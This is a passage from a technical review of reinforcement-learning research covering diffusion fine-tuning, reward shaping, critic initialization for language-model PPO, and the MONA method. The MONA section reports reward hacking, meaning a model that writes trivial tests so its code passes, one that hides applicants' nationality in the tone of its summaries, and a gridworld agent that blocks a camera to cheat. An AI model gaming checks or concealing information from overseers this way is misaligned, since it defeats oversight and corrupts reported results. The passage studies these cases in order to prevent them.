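| ReFL | 10.00 | 5.6 | 1,338 | 23.19 | 17.7 | 997 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.8 | 1,518 | 23.00 | 19.0 | 968 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 465 | 22.78 | 19.7 | 1,033 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 375 | 23.21 | 20.9 | 1,058 |

On Aesthetic Score, VGG-Flow gained more than half as much reward as ReFL while keeping almost all of the base model's diversity. On PickScore, VGG-Flow had slightly higher reward and diversity than the other methods, but also the highest FID. On the third reward, HPSv2, it nearly matched ReFL's reward (0.386 against 0.387) with more diversity (18.4 against 14.1) and a similar FID.

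ReFL also relies on the one-step prediction, increasing the prediction's reward at a randomly chosen late step. DRaFT uses the reward of the finished image instead, but it lost almost as much diversity as ReFL on Aesthetic Score. The lack of a penalty for moving away from the base model is therefore more likely to have caused the loss of diversity than errors in the prediction.

The comparison with Adjoint Matching is less direct because the two methods penalize different things, and on Aesthetic Score, Liu and colleagues set 1/β to 50,000 for VGG-Flow and 5,000 for Adjoint Matching. These settings may explain some of the gap in reward. Final scores also depend on when training stops, so they compared saved versions of each model at equal reward. They report that VGG-Flow kept more diversity and a lower FID than the other methods.

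### Two schedules for the hand-made part

To test how much the initial guess matters, Liu and colleagues replaced η_t = t² with η_t = t on Aesthetic Score. This doubles the guess at the halfway point and makes it ten times as large at t = 0.1. The reward rose faster with η_t = t, but diversity and FID at a given reward were nearly identical. They take this as a sign that final performance depends little on how they build the value gradient.

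The result fits the idea that the guess affects speed more than the outcome, but it is a weak test. Both schedules multiply the same reward gradient by a positive number, so neither points the hand-made part in a wrong direction. That part also stays in the formula throughout training and changes with the predicted image, so the experiment does not show what happens when a bad guess is present only at the start. After 400 updates the reward may still be rising, so two models can lie on the same curve without being close to their final behavior.

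In another experiment in the paper, Liu and colleagues varied 1/β from 5,000 to 50,000, which changes the objective and so the model that training should produce. Diversity at a given reward still showed no significant difference, although FID at a given reward got worse with stronger guidance. Diversity curves can therefore be similar even when the objectives differ, so the FID curves are more informative for comparing schedules.

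A harder test would use the gradient of an unrelated reward as the hand-made part, keep the true reward in the boundary term, and train until the results stopped changing. If ν could cancel the error, the resulting model would match one trained with the correct gradient.

### Biases that a perfect correction would leave

Even an exact value gradient would not lead VGG-Flow to the usual target distribution, because its objective penalizes changes in velocity instead of KL divergence. Liu and colleagues, who call this a relaxed objective, prove that the penalty limits how far the outputs can move in Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence also depends on how much the extra velocity squeezes neighboring paths together. They omit that term because it takes a lot of computation, and they argue from the quality of their images that it probably stays small.

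The Gaussian example with s² = 1 and β = 1 shows what the omission can do. Solving the relaxed problem exactly, each starting noise x₀ leads to the output

x₁ = (a + w·x₀) / (1 + w), with w = β/π

where a is the peak of the reward. The mean moves 0.76 of the way to the peak and the variance falls to 0.06, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for the target. The model moves every output towards the peak, so the outputs end up too close together.

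Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned distribution is close to the KL-regularized target only when the weight on staying near the base model, β, is relatively small. But in this example, the variance is proportionally closer to the target's when β is large. At β = 10 the variance is 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the target, while at β = 0.1 it is 0.001, compared with 0.048.

The numerical shortcuts add a separate bias. The equation for g contains derivatives that take too much memory to compute exactly, so the program estimates them from small differences and leaves out how some of them depend on the network's parameters. Liu and colleagues say this inevitably biases the result. The program also limits the largest reward gradients in each batch. These choices were the same for both schedules, so the similarity between the schedules' curves does not show that the choices are harmless.

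## Experiments on shaped rewards and initialized critics in training

The shaping theorems describe the best policy, and Wiewiora's equivalence between a shaping potential and an initial value estimate holds for values stored in a table. A neural network shares its weights between states, and its training budget may run out before it reaches the best policy. Experiments are needed to test whether a bad estimate still only slows training under those conditions.

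### When the potential does not fit the starting values

Because of that equivalence, a good potential can fail if the initial Q-values do not suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the condition from the first update. If every entry starts at Q₀ and an ordinary step has reward r, that update raises the entry only if

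r + F > (1 − γ)·Q₀

where F is the shaping reward. Suppose that γ = 0.95, r = −1, Q₀ = 0 and the potential lies between 0 and 1. F cannot exceed 0.95, so the first update lowers the entry even for a step straight towards the goal. With r = 0 and Q₀ = −1, the first update instead raises the entries of some steps that lead away from the goal, and a greedy agent repeats them.

The remedy is to add the constant b/(γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, to the potential of every nonterminal state. This adds b to the reward of every step between nonterminal states and reduces the condition to F > 0. Scaling the potential up does not solve the problem, because the goal has potential zero and the last step therefore carries a shaping reward of −Φ(s). A potential that is too large makes reaching the goal look like a loss.

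Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with a potential that always pointed to the goal, so any failure came from the mismatch. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift b matched the starting values. When every step gave a reward of -1, some of the five runs with the matching shift converged quickly, and the others did not converge at all.

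Some runs got stuck because the shift rewarded ending an episode. For Q₀ = 0, the matching shift is b = 1, which lowers all the potentials by 20. Any step that ends an episode then earns a bonus of about 20, even if the agent has only reached the 250-step limit. The stuck runs kept returning to a state where time had once run out, much as the potential in the lava task favored stepping into the lava. The shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Müller and Kudenko expect these runs to recover eventually, but within the training budget the runs ended with a different policy.

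The shift also mattered for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and it gets a reward of -1 at every step. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down to turn around. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 worked best, as the formula predicts. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 at every step, shifts of zero or below gave faster learning and a better policy than no shaping. Positive shifts left performance close to zero.

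### The agent's own estimate as the potential

The ideal potential is V*, which an agent does not know before training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues replace it with the agent's current estimate, multiplied by a constant η:

Φ(s) = η·V̂(s)

The potential Φ changes whenever V̂ does. If both converge, V̂ approaches V*/(1 + η) and Φ approaches ηV*/(1 + η). With η = 2, for example, V̂ approaches a third of V* and Φ supplies the rest. As with a fixed potential, shaping does not change the best action. Adamczyk and colleagues proved convergence in the tabular case for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

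That upper limit is low (0.11 for γ = 0.8 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99), and the best results came from values of η above it. On a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, an η of about three times the limit improved only speed, reducing the number of updates before convergence by roughly 20 percent.

Adamczyk and colleagues added the method to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The median score rose from about 45 to 60 percent of human performance, and η ≈ 2 worked best overall. With the best η for each game, scores rose by more than 10 percent in 21 games, more than doubled in five, and fell in six. These counts are probably too favorable, because choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results also favors settings that scored well by chance.

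The gain may not come from better guidance. For an agent that learns state values, the error that drives each update becomes

r + (1 + η)·[γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)] = (1 + η)·[ r/(1 + η) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) ]

This is ordinary learning with a smaller reward and a learning rate 1 + η times as large. In DQN, which learns action values, the method also has a regularizing effect, but faster updates could still explain part of the improvement. Comparing the method with DQN at several learning rates would help settle this. The Atari results also do not show whether the final policy differs, because a slower learner that is behind after a fixed number of steps might eventually catch up.

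### Direct and potential-based bonuses for a running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus on a simulated humanoid robot. They used PPO to train the robot to run and turn at commanded speeds. The baseline reward favored following the commands closely and penalized jerky movements and high forces. Three optional bonuses favored an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m, and straight, symmetrical legs. Ten runs received these bonuses directly at every step, ten received them as differences of potentials, and ten received none.

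Runs with potential-based shaping, direct bonuses and no bonuses all reached similar baseline rewards. Potential-based shaping was only slightly faster and better, but its runs varied less, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 for no bonuses. It was also much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses, which Jeon and colleagues varied from a tenth to ten times the chosen weights. Large direct bonuses made the robot sacrifice performance on the running task.

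The final policies also differed. With direct bonuses, the average body height was 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m target. With potential-based bonuses, it was 0.639 m, so the target had much less influence on the result, which agrees with the theorem.

Without bonuses, the robots ran with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this stance prevented falls early in training and then persisted, although it hindered fast turns. Both kinds of bonus removed it. So potential-based shaping changed the final policy too, apparently by keeping training away from a poor local optimum. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the best policy.

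The potential-based bonuses did not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the correct discount, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent trained with γ = 0.99. This adds 0.01·Φ(s′) to the correct bonus, which amounts to a small direct bonus. For body height, the direct bonus in the other set of runs was 200 times as large. The extra term is probably too weak to explain the straighter legs, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

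### How a critic shortened a language model's answers

Developers often initialize PPO's critic with the weights of a reward model. A standard reward model learns only from finished answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model tends to give lower scores to earlier positions, where the answer is less complete.

One experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a rule-based reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Standard PPO made the model worse from the start, and its responses became much shorter. The reward depended only on the final answer and did not favor shorter responses, which suggested that the critic was the cause.

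With generalized advantage estimation at γ = 1, the weight on a token far from the end of an answer is approximately

Â_t ≈ (weighted average of V̂ over the prefixes that follow) − V̂(s_t)

At the common setting λ = 0.95, this average mostly covers the next 20 or so tokens. The final reward is multiplied by 0.95 for each remaining token, so it is scaled by 0.006 with 100 tokens left and by practically zero with 1,000 left. So for most of a long answer, the critic alone determines which tokens training favors. If its scores rise as an answer nears completion, the weights are too high. Yuan and colleagues measured the largest excess at the earliest tokens and attribute the shorter answers to it.

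The position of a token can be only part of the explanation. The critic must also treat the candidate tokens at a position differently, because an excess shared by all of them cancels on average, like any baseline. Suppose the critic's value is −0.5 at some point, stays at −0.5 if the model checks its work, and averages −0.2 if the model begins its conclusion. The weights are then 0 for checking and 0.3 for concluding, even if checking makes a correct answer more likely.

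The critic could in principle correct itself from observed rewards, but only slowly, because it also learned with λ = 0.95. Its targets for early tokens consisted almost entirely of its own later estimates, so corrections had to spread backwards over many updates. By then the model may have stopped writing long answers, which would leave the critic with no data on them. An agent that never revisits a state whose value it underestimates has the same problem.

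### Training the critic before the policy

Yuan and colleagues' solution, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. The first is value pretraining, in which the frozen language model answers many questions and the critic trains on the rewards of the finished answers. The second applies once policy training begins. The critic uses λ = 1, so it learns from actual outcomes, while the policy keeps a smaller λ to reduce noise. With a pretrained critic, the answers no longer collapsed.

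*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds five more changes and tests the effect of removing each one. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). GRPO and DAPO do not use a critic. The two columns come from different training setups, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
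|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 47 |
| DAPO | – | 50 |
| Full method without value pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

Value pretraining mattered more than any other change in VAPO. Without it, the model's answers collapsed as they had under standard PPO, even though the critic learned from actual outcomes throughout policy training. The critic's initial error determined the final policy, though it would have faded if the values had been stored in a table.

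After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining to 30.1 percent with 100, then fell to 25.1 percent with 150. Yuan and colleagues think the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3 percent at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline and cannot bias the policy, but accuracy was lowest because the updates were noisier. (The VC-PPO row without separate λ values has the same AIME score as the λ = 1 setting and may be the same run.) They argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias, but when λ is below 1 this is true only of the baseline term.

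VAPO sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05·l)

The average in Â_t then covers roughly the next 5 percent of the answer. Removing this rule lowered the score by 15 points. Even with the rule, the final reward has a direct weight of only about two in a billion at the first token of any long answer. The estimates for early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, which may be why its initialization matters so much.

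### Group averages and sampled completions

GRPO, which DAPO later refined, removes the critic. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from the reward of each, and gives every token in an answer the same weight. This avoids bias from a value estimate, but a wrong step in a successful answer receives the same credit as the right ones, and only averaging over many answers distinguishes wrong steps from right ones.

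The comparison with standard PPO shows that a badly initialized critic is much worse than none. It is harder to say whether a good critic is better than none. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 points in the table and by 10 (48.8 to 38.9) when Yuan and colleagues allowed longer answers. VAPO beat DAPO by 10 points, but one of its changes, extra training on correct answers, does not involve the critic. Without that change, VAPO scored 54, a lead of only 4 points. Both papers came from ByteDance in early 2025.

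A third option is to have the model finish each partial answer several times and average the rewards. This gives an unbiased estimate of the value at that point but takes a lot of computation. With nine completions at each of 100 points in a 5,000-token answer, the model would write about 2.25 million tokens, 450 times the length of the answer. The estimated chance of success at each point would still have a standard error of up to 17 percentage points. A trained critic can reuse what it learned from other answers, at the risk of a lasting error.

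### Replacing the future on purpose

In the mathematics experiments, the researchers wanted the policy with the highest reward. If the reward has a loophole, they may prefer that training never find that policy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a deliberate substitution to prevent reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximizes

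immediate reward + expected future reward

while MONA maximizes

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Rewards at later steps do not affect the training of earlier steps, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that increases later rewards unless the overseer approves of the setup.

Adding the approval as a potential would not achieve this, because the trick would remain optimal. MONA instead has the same form as heuristic-guided reinforcement learning at λ = 0. Cheng and colleagues accepted the resulting bias to speed up learning. In MONA the bias is intended, because the overseer's estimate leaves out whatever the agent could gain by a trick the overseer does not foresee. A more accurate estimate can even be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true optimal value of the future,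 MONA finds the optimal policy for the given reward. That policy exploits any loophole the reward has.

The MONA paper tests its method in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The model is rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to make its own tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. MONA used the same rewards, but the code's reward did not affect the training of the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

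In the second environment, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then makes a decision from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. A model that doesn't use nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded this by encoding nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

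The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing in both boxes for more reward. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. In the published results with PPO, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Training with MONA also eliminated the cheating when it began from a policy that always cheated, so the final policy resulted from the changed objective rather than a favorable starting point.

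With this protection, an agent learns only what the overseer can foresee, so it will also miss good strategies that would surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Noisy approval made the agent in Camera Dropbox less competent. Letting it optimize over more steps restored some performance but made cheating more likely. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable and fixable.

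The method depends above all on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. The approval must reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, without using its actual outcome. A powerful predictor can cause the same problem. If it predicts that a trick will earn a high reward but gives the overseer only the predicted reward, the overseer will approve the trick unknowingly.

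An overseer's approval would often come from a trained network that makes errors. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this case. He rebuilt the public code and confirmed the published contrast from the original result files, without repeating the full PPO training. For new runs, he trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval would remain safe after full training.
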